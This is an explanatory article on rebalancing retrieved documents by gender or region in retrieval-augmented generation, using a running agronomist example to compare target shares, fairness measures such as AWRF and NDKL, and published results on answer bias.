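# Rebalancing Retrieved Documents by Group to Make AI Answers Fairer

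## How retrieved documents shape an answer, and why their group matters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents from a collection and gives them to a language model along with a question. The model answers using those documents and what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. A survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that the method has since spread to nearly every setting where a language model answers from outside text. The reasons are mostly practical. A model's knowledge ends with its training. Training it further on a company's files or yesterday's news requires access to its internal parameters, which many vendors do not give, but adding a document to the collection does not.

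But the documents have their own slant. When a question has several good answers, some women and some men, the choice of documents can make the model more likely to name a woman or a man. Researchers have tried to correct this bias by changing which documents the model receives, and in what order, based on the group each document is about.

### From the question to the answer

A student might ask an encyclopedia's question-answering system for notable agronomists. The system passes five biographies to the model, whose answer could truthfully name a man, a woman or both. *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how documents can change the answer to a similar question. The model is asked whether Hana Meisel, a woman agronomist who founded an agricultural school, or Theodor Bergmann, a male agronomist, is relevant to agriculture. Without documents,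 it answers "Both". With two passages about Meisel and one about Bergmann, it answers "Hana Meisel", which is true but leaves out Bergmann.

The system answers the student's question using a retriever, usually a reranker, then a cut-off and a generator, and each can change the mix of women and men.

The retriever searches the whole collection and returns a pool of candidates. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of 30. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026), a small study built on questions much like the student's, uses 50. The retriever picks the pool by giving each document a relevance score, a number for how well the document fits the question. Older retrievers compute the score from shared words. The most common kind today turns the question and each document into lists of numbers. A well-trained one places texts of similar meaning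 close together, so closeness can serve as the score.

Word matching fails when a question and a passage share a meaning but no vocabulary, as Tang and colleagues note. If the biographies of several women call them botanists or founders of farm schools and never use the word "agronomist", a word-matching retriever will tend to miss those biographies, although nobody put gender into the scoring. Comparing meanings helps with vocabulary but does not guarantee balance. Park and colleagues, citing earlier work on search, note that a retrieval system can reproduce the stereotypes in its collection even when the query has no gender connotation. Imbalance can also arise because systems usually cut long documents into passages before the search, so one person can fill two of the five places, as Meisel does in the illustration.

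A reranker then scores the pool again. The first search is meant to miss as little as possible, while reranking is meant to move the best candidates to the top. The reranker cannot add a biography that the retriever missed, but it can move one from twentieth place to third, or the reverse, so its effect on the group mix is separate from the retriever's. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) compares rerankers that write out a chain of reasoning before ranking with rerankers that do not, and checks how closely the groups' places in each ranking match a chosen target.

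After that comes the cut-off. Only the k highest-scoring documents go on to the language model, and k is often 5. An invented end to the student's search shows how blunt this step is:

| Rank | Biography of | Relevance score | Reaches the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a man | 0.91 | yes |
| 2 | a man | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | a man | 0.88 | yes |
| 4 | a woman | 0.87 | yes |
| 5 | a man | 0.86 | yes |
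| 6 | a woman | 0.85 | no |
| 7 | a woman | 0.84 | no |

Three of the seven candidates are women, but only one of the five selected is. The sixth biography scores just 0.01 less than the fifth, but it cannot affect the answer because it isn't selected.

The generator is the language model that writes the answer. The system usually pastes the five texts into the generator's input next to the question. The generator also has biases from its training. Kim and Diaz (2025), in *Towards Fair RAG*, warn that fair retrieval may not lead to fair use of the documents, because some of them can be in the input without influencing what the model writes. The answer can therefore be more or less balanced than the set of biographies retrieved for it.

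The process described so far is a fixed pipeline, which runs the same steps for every question. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the language model determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. One answer may then draw on several retrieved lists, and the wording of the model's queries also affects the group mix. Most research on rebalancing assumes a fixed pipeline, and its methods would need some adaptation to work across a series of searches.

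### Protected groups

A fairness measure compares at least two groups, and the protected group is the one it is meant to safeguard. The term comes from law. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) starts with groups that the law protects from discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, age, disability or religion, then broadens the term to suit its subject. Wu and colleagues compare women (protected) with men and, in a second set of questions, people from outside Europe (protected) with Europeans.

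The label reflects the researcher's choice and does not imply that a given system disadvantages the group. In the Meisel example, the lean favours the protected group. Two-way comparisons can also miss harm to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, because neither comparison reveals it. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this argument about American discrimination law in 1989, using the case of Black women denied promotions that went to Black men and to white women.

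In the agronomist example, a document belongs to the group of the person it describes. A biography of Hana Meisel counts as a document about a woman, whoever wrote it.

### How rank became a matter of fairness

The idea of correcting a ranked list for fairness is older than RAG and was developed for human searchers. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces the concern to work from 1996 and 2000 which recognised that a search engine's ranking rules can carry social, political and moral values. Most engines followed a rule that looked neutral, the Probability Ranking Principle, which ranks items from most to least likely to be relevant. For many common measures of search quality, no other order serves the searcher better.

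Singh and Joachims asked whether that order is also fair to the people in the list. In their account, a ranking distributes exposure, the scarce attention that an item receives because of its position. People look mostly at the top few results, so a small lead in relevance can become a large lead in attention.

In an example from Singh and Joachims, six people apply for a software job. Three men have relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run the search would find the applicant relevant. Ranking by relevance puts all three men above all three women. The example uses a standard assumption about how fast attention falls with rank, and does not measure how employers actually read such a list. Under that assumption, if first place receives 1 unit of exposure, the men receive 0.71 on average and the women 0.39. Singh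 and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, which roughly matches the absolute difference of 0.32 units, but the women receive about 45% less than the men. This gap results from an average difference in relevance of 0.03.

Even when two biographies are equally relevant, one must come first. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, define an item's exposure as the average attention it receives over repeated runs of the same query. If a system returns the same order every time, the biography in first place gets more attention on every run, so their exposure never evens out.

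### What changes when the reader is a model

If a language model is given only the top five results, the sixth biography never enters its input, whereas a person could scroll down to it. Kim and Diaz therefore replace the sloping attention curve with a step, in which each of the top k documents receives full attention and the rest receive none. They do this partly for simplicity and partly because model developers have been working to make models attend more evenly to their input. Dehghan and McDonald (2026) make the same assumption in *Who Benefits from RAG?*. Under this assumption, the women's exposure in the student's search is their share of the top five biographies, which is one in five, or 20%.

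Others do not accept that the five places are equal. Tikoo objects to simple quotas because a system can meet them by placing women's biographies at the bottom, where they receive less attention. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) lets the influence of each place differ and estimates it separately for each language model. This seems safer than assuming that every place has equal influence, or that influence follows the same curve as for people skimming search results, because there is no particular reason to expect either pattern in a language model.

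RAG also changes what counts as a good document. Search researchers judge a document by its relevance to the question. For RAG, Kim and Diaz, and Dehghan and McDonald, prefer to judge it by its usefulness, meaning how much better the model answers with that one document than with none. A relevant document isn't always useful. A biography of a famous agronomist may be relevant but add nothing, because the model already knew the facts. A biography of an obscure one may contain the only mention of her that the model ever receives. Relevance scores are therefore a poor guide to how much an answer would lose if a system ranked a document lower.

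Job searches and AI answers also differ in what has to be fair. A job search gives the user a ranked list, and applicants gain or lose by their place in it. The student asking about agronomists may never look at the list of retrieved documents. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that methods from fair ranking do not carry over directly, because the retrieved documents matter through their effect on the answer, and fairness should be judged there.

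### Fair to whom

Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish three parties who can have a complaint about the student's answer: subjects, providers and consumers.

Subjects are the people the documents describe. If answers about agronomists keep naming men, women in the field go unmentioned and students get a false picture of who works in it. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men has a similar effect. The people missing from the results may suffer no direct material loss, but the results help sustain a stereotype.

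Providers, who write or publish the documents, stand to gain or lose readers, citations and sometimes money. In Kim and Diaz's example, four companies have equally relevant pages for a question about running shoes. If the system always passes the same two pages to the model, the other two companies will probably be missing from every answer.

Consumers are the people who ask the questions, and a system can be unfair to them by serving some worse than others. Dehghan and McDonald study a related problem, in which questions are grouped by what they are about rather than by who asks them. Their example is a request for an article on population trends in the rural counties of the Great Plains. Most demographic studies deal with larger populations, so the system may find little on rural counties, or the model may rely on the urban studies it was given. Either way, the article will be worse than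 one about cities. It would be just as poor for someone from Chicago as for someone who lives in those counties.

Making results fairer to one party can leave them just as unfair to the others. For example, five biographies with a good balance of women and men may all come from one publisher. Fairness to providers can be averaged over many searches, because a publisher left out of one search can be shown more in later ones. Ekstrand and colleagues doubt that this is enough for subjects, because a student who receives an all-male list gains nothing from the all-female list that someone else receives. Research on rebalancing by gender mainly concerns subjects, although it borrows many of its tools from work on providers.

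### The intervention

Rebalancing changes the proportion and order of relevant documents about each group. Wu and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2024. In the student's search, a system could replace the man in fifth place with the woman in sixth. The five biographies would then include two women, and their summed relevance would fall from 4.42 to 4.41. With the women in fourth and fifth place, they would have 40% of the documents but only 28% of the exposure, if attention fell with rank as it does in the job example. Moving them to first and third would raise their exposure to 51% with the same five documents. Because rebalancing doesn't change the language model, it can work even where a vendor keeps the model closed. However, it can't supply a second woman's biography if the collection has only one. It also needs a target, and an even split is not always the right one. Zhao and colleagues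 aim for an even split of answers only because they built their questions so that neither group offers the better answer.

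## Choosing the groups and the target share

Suppose the collection has 30 biographies relevant to the student's question about notable agronomists, 24 of men and 6 of women, and the language model will receive five of them. To rebalance the five, a system needs a target for how many should be of women. That target could be one, two or three, depending on which proposal the system follows.

### Candidate targets

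Under equal shares, women get half the places regardless of how many women are in the pool. Five places could go to three women and two men. The list would then include half of the women's biographies and one in twelve of the men's, so a woman's biography would be six times as likely as a man's to reach the model.

A target can instead match the relevant pool. Women are the subject of 20% of the relevant biographies, so this target would give them one place in five. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe this kind of target in LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. The tool aims for the same gender mix among the top results as among everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria. Geyik and colleagues connect this with equal opportunity, since a qualified woman then has the same chance of appearing near the top as a qualified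 man. The target is also simple to explain, because a recruiter looking for sales associates in Anchorage, Alaska, would see the same gender mix in the results as among sales associates there.

If the target share is meant to match a population, it depends heavily on which population is chosen. About half the world's people are women, so matching the world's population gives much the same target as equal shares. If 40% of working agronomists were women (an invented figure), matching the profession would give women two places. The population could also be everything in the collection. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) counts 353,933 English Wikipedia articles about women and 1,495,647 about men, which would make the target for women 19%, or roughly one place.

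TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is an annual event at which the US standards agency NIST compares search systems on shared data. It has had a track on fair ranking since 2019, according to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021). In the 2022 track, systems ranked Wikipedia articles for editors looking for pages to improve. The organisers decided against matching the pool, which would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's known biases, and against equal shares, which would ignore real differences in relevance. They also could not find good data on what the mix would be without those biases. For gender, they settled on the average of the shares in the relevant pool and equal shares. For the agronomists this gives 35%, halfway between the pool's 20% and an equal share of 50%.

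Averaging in this way keeps the target at about a quarter or more, however few women the pool contains. For one of the track's queries, which mostly concerned athletes, the target works out at 26% women among articles with a known gender, although the same figures imply that only about 2% of those articles were about women. The organisers' argument does not specifically support equal weights for the two halves. A 70:30 mix in favour of the pool would give the agronomists a target of 29%.

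The remaining proposal divides attention rather than places. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) give the example of a group that contributes 10% of the relevance to a request and should therefore receive about 10% of the exposure. If all 30 biographies were equally relevant, the women's share would be 20%. It would be 19% if the men's relevance averaged 0.80 and the women's 0.75, and 11% if the women's averaged 0.40. In the software-job example, the same rule would raise the women's share of exposure from about 36% to 49%.

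"Equal exposure" is ambiguous in this literature. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) defines a group's exposure as the average over its documents. Equal averages would give the six women 20% of the total exposure, because they are a fifth of the pool. Raj and Ekstrand add up the exposure of a group's documents, so equality means 50% for each group, and a woman's biography would on average get four times the exposure of a man's.

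### Rounding, and averaging over questions

Nobody can put two and a half women on a list. Geyik and colleagues handle fractions by rounding at every rank. If a group's target is p, the first i places should hold at least p × i of its members, rounded down, and at most p × i, rounded up. They consider the lower limit more important for fairness. Applied to the agronomists, the rule gives:

| Target | Women's share | Exact places | Whole places allowed | First woman no lower than |
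|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 2.5 | 2 or 3 | 2nd |
| Profession (invented figure) | 40% | 2 | 2 | 3rd |
| TREC average | 35% | 1.75 | 1 or 2 | 3rd |
| Relevant pool | 20% | 1 | 1 | 5th |

Under equal shares, the first two places must go to one woman and one man, and so must the next two. The fifth can go to either. If it always goes to a man because he scores slightly higher on relevance, every list will satisfy the rule with two women, but women will hold only 40% of the places across all questions.

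Whether that counts as a failure depends on where the target applies. Three invented systems, each answering 100 questions with an equal target, show the difference:

| Lists the system produces | Women's share over all questions | Average distance from half, per list |
|---|---|---|
| Two women in every list | 40% | 10 points |
| Two women in 50 lists, three in 50 | 50% | 10 points |
| No women in 50 lists, only women in 50 | 50% | 50 points |

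The overall share is the same for the last two systems, although one of them gives every student a one-sided list. The average distance per list is the same for the first two, although one of them always errs against women. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) shows this second problem in recommender systems, where averaging the squared error for each user and item hides whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same group.

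In RAG, biases on different topics can cancel out in an average. Park and colleagues subtracted the rate of answers naming only the woman from the rate naming only the man. The average over nine topics was -0.0004, which looks neutral, but the average absolute gap was 0.0175 because some topics favoured men and others favoured women. Zhao and colleagues judge balance over a whole question set, so opposite biases could cancel out in their results too. It seems sensible to report both the signed and absolute averages.

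### Counting attention

Counting places ignores where in the list the women appear. Position-discounted exposure gives each rank i a weight v(i) that falls with rank, then works out each group's share of the total weight:

exposure share of a group = (sum of v(i) over the ranks the group holds) ÷ (sum of v(i) over all k ranks)

The job example used v(i) = 1/log₂(i + 1), so the first five places weigh 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. The TREC track used 1/log₂(max(i, 2)), so the first two places weigh 1 each and the next three weigh 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If the list has only one woman, her share of the exposure under the TREC curve is 28%, 28%, 18%, 14% or 12% as her rank goes from first to fifth, so no single list can meet an exposure target of exactly 20%.

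The choice of curve can change whether a group appears to get too little exposure or too much. Suppose women hold first and fifth place and the target is 50%. They have 40% of the exposure under the TREC curve and 47% under the curve from the job example, but 55% if attention halves at every rank. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) found in simulated audits that the same ranking could look biased for or against a protected group, depending on the model of human attention.

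**Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF)** turns the comparison with a target into one score. Sapiezynski and colleagues devised the measure and Raj and Ekstrand named it. In the TREC version, d(g) is group g's exposure share, t(g) its target, and m(g) the average of the two:

AWRF = 1 − ½ Σ d(g) log₂[d(g)/m(g)] − ½ Σ t(g) log₂[t(g)/m(g)]

The quantity subtracted from 1 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they have no group in common, so a perfect list scores 1. (In Raj and Ekstrand's version the score is the distance itself, and 0 is best.)

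Take a list with one woman, in third place, and the TREC target of 35%. Her exposure share is 0.177 and the men's is 0.823, which makes the midpoints 0.264 and 0.736. The first sum comes to 0.030 and the second to 0.026. Half of each, subtracted from 1, leaves 0.972. The same calculation for other lists and targets gives:

| List of five | Target 20% | Target 35% | Target 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No women | 0.892 | 0.798 | 0.689 |
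| One woman, in third place | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.913 |
| Two women, in second and fourth place | 0.958 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

The best list changes with the target. AWRF also penalizes exclusion only lightly, since a list with no women scores 0.89 against the pool target. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) gives a more extreme example, with a target of 90% for the larger group and 10% for the smaller. AWRF approaches 0.948 as the larger group's exposure approaches 100%. An AWRF above 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score for total exclusion.

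In the TREC track, a system's final score was AWRF multiplied by nDCG, a standard relevance measure that is highest when relevant documents come first. AWRF ranged from 0.44 to 0.52 across the runs and nDCG from 0.52 to 0.72, so relevance had more influence on who won. The highest AWRF, 0.525, came from runs that ranked by relevance alone. Fairness methods brought no visible gain on the fairness measure in this contest, but only five teams took part, which is too few to conclude that the methods don't work.

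**Normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL)**, from Geyik and colleagues, checks the mix after every rank. With p(g, i) for group g's share of the first i places:

NDKL = (1/Z) Σ over i of [1/log₂(i + 1)] × Σ over g of p(g, i) ln[p(g, i)/t(g)]

Z is the sum of the rank weights, and a score of 0 is best. For a list of five with women in second and fourth place and an equal target for women and men, the inner sums after each rank are 0.693, 0, 0.057, 0 and 0.020. Their weighted sum is 0.729, and dividing it by Z, which is 2.948, gives a score of 0.247. A list of five men scores 0.693 against the same target.

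About 95% of that 0.247 comes from first place, which holds only one person and so can never be half female. A short list with an equal target therefore cannot score 0. Geyik and colleagues also point out that NDKL does not show which group is disadvantaged. Moving the two women from second and fourth place to first and third raises their exposure from 36% to 51%, on the same rank weights, but leaves the score at exactly 0.247. NDKL also becomes infinite if a group with a target of zero appears in the list. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, preferred in *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022), always stays finite.

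Raj and Ekstrand ran many of the measures (though not NDKL) on the same search and book-recommendation data. The measures often disagreed about which systems were fairer, and pairs that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. For single rankings, Raj and Ekstrand recommend AWRF as the most adaptable measure. A claim that one system is fairer than another means little without knowing which measure, attention curve and target were used.

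### Whether to correct at all

The first argument for correction is that the relevance scores may be biased. Geyik and colleagues note that models trained on data with social biases learn those biases and can reinforce them. If the women agronomists average 0.75 partly for that reason, exposure in proportion to relevance repeats the bias while appearing neutral. Matching the pool avoids bias in the scores, but the collection may also be biased. Perhaps only six women have biographies because editors wrote fewer articles about women than about men of equal standing. Raj and Ekstrand see a use here for measures that ignore relevance, since a large gap between groups can be a sign that the relevance data are unfair.

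But the gap can also be real. If few women could enter agronomy in some period, a list with three women out of five misrepresents the profession at that time, and a student might conclude that it was open to women. Geyik and colleagues make the related criticism that targets based on all candidates ignore qualifications.

Balancing groups can also push out better evidence. The swap in the seven-biography example reduced relevance only slightly because the two scores were almost tied. If the woman in sixth place had scored 0.60, the swap would have lowered summed relevance by 0.26, or about 6%, and the model would not have received the displaced biography. Raj and Ekstrand warn that relying only on measures that ignore relevance may lower the quality of a ranking.

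One reply is to defend a balanced target only for questions on which both groups' candidates are equally correct. The two RAG studies that use a balanced target restrict themselves to such questions. Park and colleagues pair a woman and a man who are both correct answers, so the right response is "Both". Zhao and colleagues add that a systematic imbalance on their questions shows a preference under their test conditions, but does not make each individual answer unfair.

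For those questions, the reply addresses the worry about the historical record. The model is given one woman and one man, both correct answers, so the 24-to-6 split in the pool doesn't matter. The reply addresses the worry about evidence less well, because one candidate's biography may still be much more informative than the other's.

The student's question is looser than either study's. "Name a notable agronomist" has many correct answers, and an even split over many such requests seems defensible. "Who led the agronomy society in 1920?" has only one, so no target should apply. A request for the five most notable agronomists falls between these cases. One could argue for either the pool target or the TREC average, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what the list is for. The TREC organisers chose their average to help editors find articles to improve, and showing an editor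 an extra biography of a woman does little harm. Adding one is riskier when a student takes the answer as a description of the field.

### Where the labels come from

Any target requires knowing which group each document belongs to. The TREC labels come from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, which lists a sex or gender for 99.98% of the people with Wikipedia biographies. Park and colleagues evaluate partly on questions made from the TREC data, as does the study behind the Meisel example, so these labels matter beyond the original contest.

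The raw data contain 26 values for gender, which the organisers reduced to male, female, a combined third category and unknown. They merged trans women with women and trans men with men, and acknowledge that this counts trans men, who are probably under-represented, as part of the dominant group. The third category has 571 articles and covers people recorded as non-binary, intersex, genderfluid, hijra and more than a dozen other values. The organisers call this grouping debatable. A two-way comparison leaves out the third category entirely. Zhao and colleagues, who compare only women and men, say that this sets the scope of their test and is not meant as a full account of gender.

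Volunteers can also get a label wrong. English Wikipedia's policy favours a person's most recent reliably sourced self-identification, and it probably guides many Wikidata editors too. Ekstrand and colleagues judged the remaining errors tolerable because the track computes aggregate statistics and makes no decisions about individuals. That reasoning applies only partly to a rebalancing system, which moves a particular person's biography up or down because of the label.

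Gender labels on Wikipedia are close to the best case. Only 74% of the people on Wikidata have a recorded country of citizenship, and the TREC organisers could not easily tell whether the gaps are random or concentrated in certain regions. A company's own files may have no labels at all. Raj and Ekstrand describe two common ways to handle a missing label: leave the document out of the group totals, or treat "unknown" as a group. Leaving it out can distort a short list badly. If the only woman among the five is in third place and her label is missing, the list looks entirely male, and its AWRF against the 35% target drops from 0.972 to 0.798. The organisers treated "unknown" as a group and set its target from the relevant articles alone, because they could not use world population figures to work out how many articles ought to have a gender.

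Passages are harder to label than whole articles. A passage from a man's biography may be mostly about his wife, yet it inherits his label. AWRF allows partial membership, so a passage about a woman and a man could count half towards each group. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024) gives documents partial membership based on the words they contain, using a list of terms for each group. This method needs no database, but it measures how gendered a text's vocabulary is, which may not match the gender of the person described.

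Finer groups soon outnumber the places in the results. Two genders and 20 world regions make 40 combinations, so if each biography belongs to one of them, five biographies leave at least 35 combinations unrepresented. The TREC organisers crossed gender with region, occupation, the popularity of the article and other attributes, which produced more than 11 million combinations. This may help explain a result in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, which scored only the top ten articles on the TREC data. AWRF stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 for every reranker, while nDCG ranged from 0.247 to 1.000. The runs in the original track returned 500 articles each and had AWRF scores of at least 0.44. If the ten-article scores used the same combined groups, no reranker could have come close to the target, and the flat scores are little evidence of whether some rerankers are fairer than others.

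## Measuring whether answers favour a group

AWRF and NDKL score the list of documents. Scoring the answers requires a large set of questions that give no reason to favour either group, and a rule for turning the replies into a number. Studies sometimes use the same name for measures with different rules.

### Questions with known answers

Wu and colleagues built their questions from the TREC 2022 data. Each of the track's 48 queries stands for a WikiProject, a group of Wikipedia editors who look after one subject, such as agriculture. For each topic, they drew 100 random pairs of a woman and a man, 4,800 in total, and repeated this for each of four scenarios. Park and colleagues count 50 topics in the released data, so the published total may be slightly off. The model is asked who is relevant to the topic and must choose the man, the woman, "Both", "Neither" or "Insufficient information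 to decide".

| Scenario | The man is | The woman is | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | relevant | relevant | the man, the woman or "Both" |
| S2 | irrelevant | irrelevant | "Neither" |
| S3 | irrelevant | relevant | the woman |
| S4 | relevant | irrelevant | the man |

The location questions, which compare people from outside Europe with Europeans, use the same four scenarios.

The "irrelevant" labels are less reliable than the "relevant" ones. Wu and colleagues took the irrelevant people from other topics' lists of relevant people, and Ekstrand and colleagues warn that almost every WikiProject's list is incomplete. A chemist who spent her career on fertiliser might be missing from the agriculture list, and a model that called her relevant would be marked wrong. Such errors lower accuracy in S2, S3 and S4, but they distort the comparison between groups only if editors overlook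 one group's articles more often than the other's.

### Exact match and group disparity

Exact match is the share of replies that agree with an accepted answer. Group disparity (GD) compares the groups within those accepted replies. In S1, let W be the number of replies that name only the woman, M the number that name only the man, and B the number that say "Both":

GD = (W − M) ÷ (W + M + B)

Suppose a system gives 1,000 replies, of which 500 are "Both", 200 name the woman, 260 name the man and 40 are wrong. Exact match is 960/1,000, or 0.96. GD is (200 − 260)/960, or −0.0625, so the replies lean towards men.

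Exact match is lenient because it accepts either name alone as well as "Both". A system that named the woman 480 times, the man 480 times and never said "Both" would also score 0.96, with a GD of zero, although it left out a correct person every time. Park and colleagues accept only "Both", so they would give the first system 50% and the second 0%. They also calculate GD by dividing by all questions and subtracting the women's rate from the men's, so their GD for the first system would be +0.06, while Wu and colleagues would report −0.0625.

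In S2 nobody is relevant, so GD compares mistakes. It is (W − M) ÷ (W + M), where W is the number of replies naming the woman and M the number naming the man. Any other reply does not count. (The published formula also puts the women's count in the men's line, evidently a misprint.) A system that makes very few mistakes could therefore still have a high GD. If it named the woman three times and the man once in 4,800 questions, its GD would be +0.5.

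### Equalised-odds gaps

S3 and S4 are mirror images, so Wu and colleagues compare them with each other. They borrow equalised odds, a standard that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed for classifiers in 2016. It requires the same rate of correct detections in both groups, and the same rate of false alarms. This gives two gaps:

Hit gap = share of S3 replies naming the woman − share of S4 replies naming the man

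False-alarm gap = share of S4 replies naming the woman − share of S3 replies naming the man

With ordinary retrieval, the system named the woman in 44.2% of S3 questions and the man in 48.0% of S4 questions, so the hit gap was −0.038. It named only the wrong person in under 2% of cases for either gender, and the false-alarm gap was below 0.001. Neither gap includes the remaining replies, which made up more than half of those in S3.

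### Results on a 2024 model

Wu and colleagues compared six methods. Zero-Shot uses no documents. Naive passes the retrieved documents straight to the model, and Selective-Context compresses them first. SKR decides for each question whether to retrieve, FLARE retrieves when the model's confidence is low partway through its answer, and Iter-RetGen alternates between retrieving and writing. Except where noted below, the generator was the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, and it received five documents, each cut to its first 100 words. Newer models may be biased differently.

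| Method | Exact match, S1 gender | "Both", S1 gender | GD, S1 gender | GD, S1 location | Hit gap, gender | Hit gap, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Shot | 0.876 | 50% | −0.0150 | +0.1191 | +0.0057 | +0.1208 |
| Naive | 0.905 | 49% | −0.0219 | −0.0294 | −0.0382 | −0.0788 |
| Selective-Context | 0.882 | 43% | +0.0083 | −0.0012 | +0.0071 | −0.0448 |
| SKR | 0.890 | 49% | −0.0115 | +0.0161 | −0.0261 | +0.0022 |
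| FLARE | 0.812 | 57% | −0.0198 | +0.0969 | +0.0265 | +0.1342 |
| Iter-RetGen | 0.888 | 41% | +0.0239 | −0.0161 | +0.0018 | −0.0714 |

The "Both" column follows from the published shares, and ranking the methods by it nearly reverses their order. FLARE has the lowest exact match but produces "Both" most often, so it would rank first under Park and colleagues' stricter rule. Zero-Shot would rise from fifth to second.

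The gender leans in S1 are small. For Naive, GD comes from about 4,342 accepted replies, of which 1,052 name only the man and 957 only the woman. If a and b are those two shares and n is the number of accepted replies, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √[(a + b − (a − b)²) ÷ n]

This gives a margin of ±0.020. Naive, FLARE and Iter-RetGen fall just outside their margins, and the other three methods fall inside. The formula also treats all pairs as independent, but pairs on the same topic are not, so the true margins are probably wider. The S1 gender figures are therefore weak evidence of any lean.

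The result is much clearer for location. In S1, the model favoured people from outside Europe by 12 points without documents, but favoured Europeans by 3 points with them. The hit gap moved by 20 points in the same direction. Results for SKR and FLARE, which retrieve selectively, stayed closer to those of the model without documents. Wu and colleagues examined the separate parts of the system only for gender, so it remains unclear whether the shift comes from the collection, the retriever or how the model reads the documents.

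When neither person was relevant, retrieval made the answers much less accurate. Exact match in S2 on gender was 0.52 without documents, 0.22 with Naive and 0.17 with Iter-RetGen. A likely reason is that the question contains both names, so the retriever returns their biographies and the model treats a biography in its input as a sign of relevance. When the model wrongly named one person, it named the woman more often under all six methods, with GD between +0.03 and +0.22.

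Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness trade off, because the most accurate method was not the fairest in any of the eight combinations of scenario and dataset. But with six methods, this would happen about 23% of the time even if accuracy and fairness were unrelated. The results support the weaker claim that choosing a system for its accuracy does not guarantee balance.

A positive score can also be bad for the protected group. One of Wu and colleagues' tests used questions about rich and poor people from BBQ, a benchmark for stereotypes. In one example, a neighbourhood has a rich part and a poor part, and the question is which group uses drugs. The right answer is that nobody can tell. On ambiguous questions like this, when Naive chose a group, it chose poor people 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues count this as a bias towards the protected group, although being chosen in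 the drugs example means being accused of drug use.

The wording of the question can also change the result. When Wu and colleagues asked which person was *irrelevant*, accuracy fell and the lean towards women generally grew. However, their template for these questions still included the instruction to "select the relevant answer", so the model may have been reacting to contradictory instructions.

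### Retrievers and the number of documents

The choice of retriever changed the S1 gender results more than any other part of the system. With BM25, a standard word-matching formula, the results leaned more towards women than with E5-base, which compares meanings and came closest to balance. With E5-large, a bigger version of E5-base, they leaned strongly towards men.

Wu and colleagues measured how high each person's own article ranked. The reciprocal rank is 1 for an article in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and 0 for an article outside the top five. The mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over the questions, was 0.543 for women and 0.434 for men with E5-base, and 0.204 for women and 0.242 for men with E5-large.

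Ranks and answers shift in the same direction, but by different amounts. Women had a clear advantage in rank with E5-base, but the answers were nearly even. Men had a much smaller advantage with E5-large, but the answers strongly favoured them. E5-large also ranked both groups' articles far lower, which is surprising for a larger retriever and makes it hard to separate bias from poor retrieval. Park and colleagues found no simple link either. Across nine topics on each of two datasets, the system favoured the person whose article reached the top five more often in only nine of the 18 cases. Placing the articles by hand, as in the golden-document test, gives clearer evidence.

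Wu and colleagues also varied the number of documents. Most methods leaned heavily towards women with one document and were closest to balance with five. A plausible reason is that a single document can usually support only one of the two people. With Naive, however, GD went from +0.0415 with two documents to −0.0219 with five, changing from a lean towards women to a lean towards men. It is an open question whether ten documents would bring it back towards balance or push it further towards men.

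The generator also affects which group answers favour, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. Wu and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 shifted answers towards men under every method. Park and colleagues used the same model on different questions, with a reranker added, and it favoured women on all nine topics. The group a model favours on one question set therefore does not reliably predict which group it will favour on another.

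### The output bias score, and what refusals do to it

Zhao and colleagues use a simpler measure from *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025). Each reply scores +1 if it names the woman, −1 if it names the man, and 0 otherwise. The output bias score is the average over all questions.

The gender test has 220 questions, made from 55 occupations and four templates. One question asks for a person whose work as a philosopher had impact, and offers Plato and Susanne Langer. The model must pick A or B and cannot answer "Both", so scores are much larger than GD and the two should not be compared directly. Llama 3.1 scored −0.073 without documents and −0.664 with five. The margin of error for 220 questions is about ±0.13, so the first score doesn't establish a lean. The second clearly shows a lean towards men, as the model named the man about 83% of the time. The document collection has about three biographies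 of men for every one of a woman.

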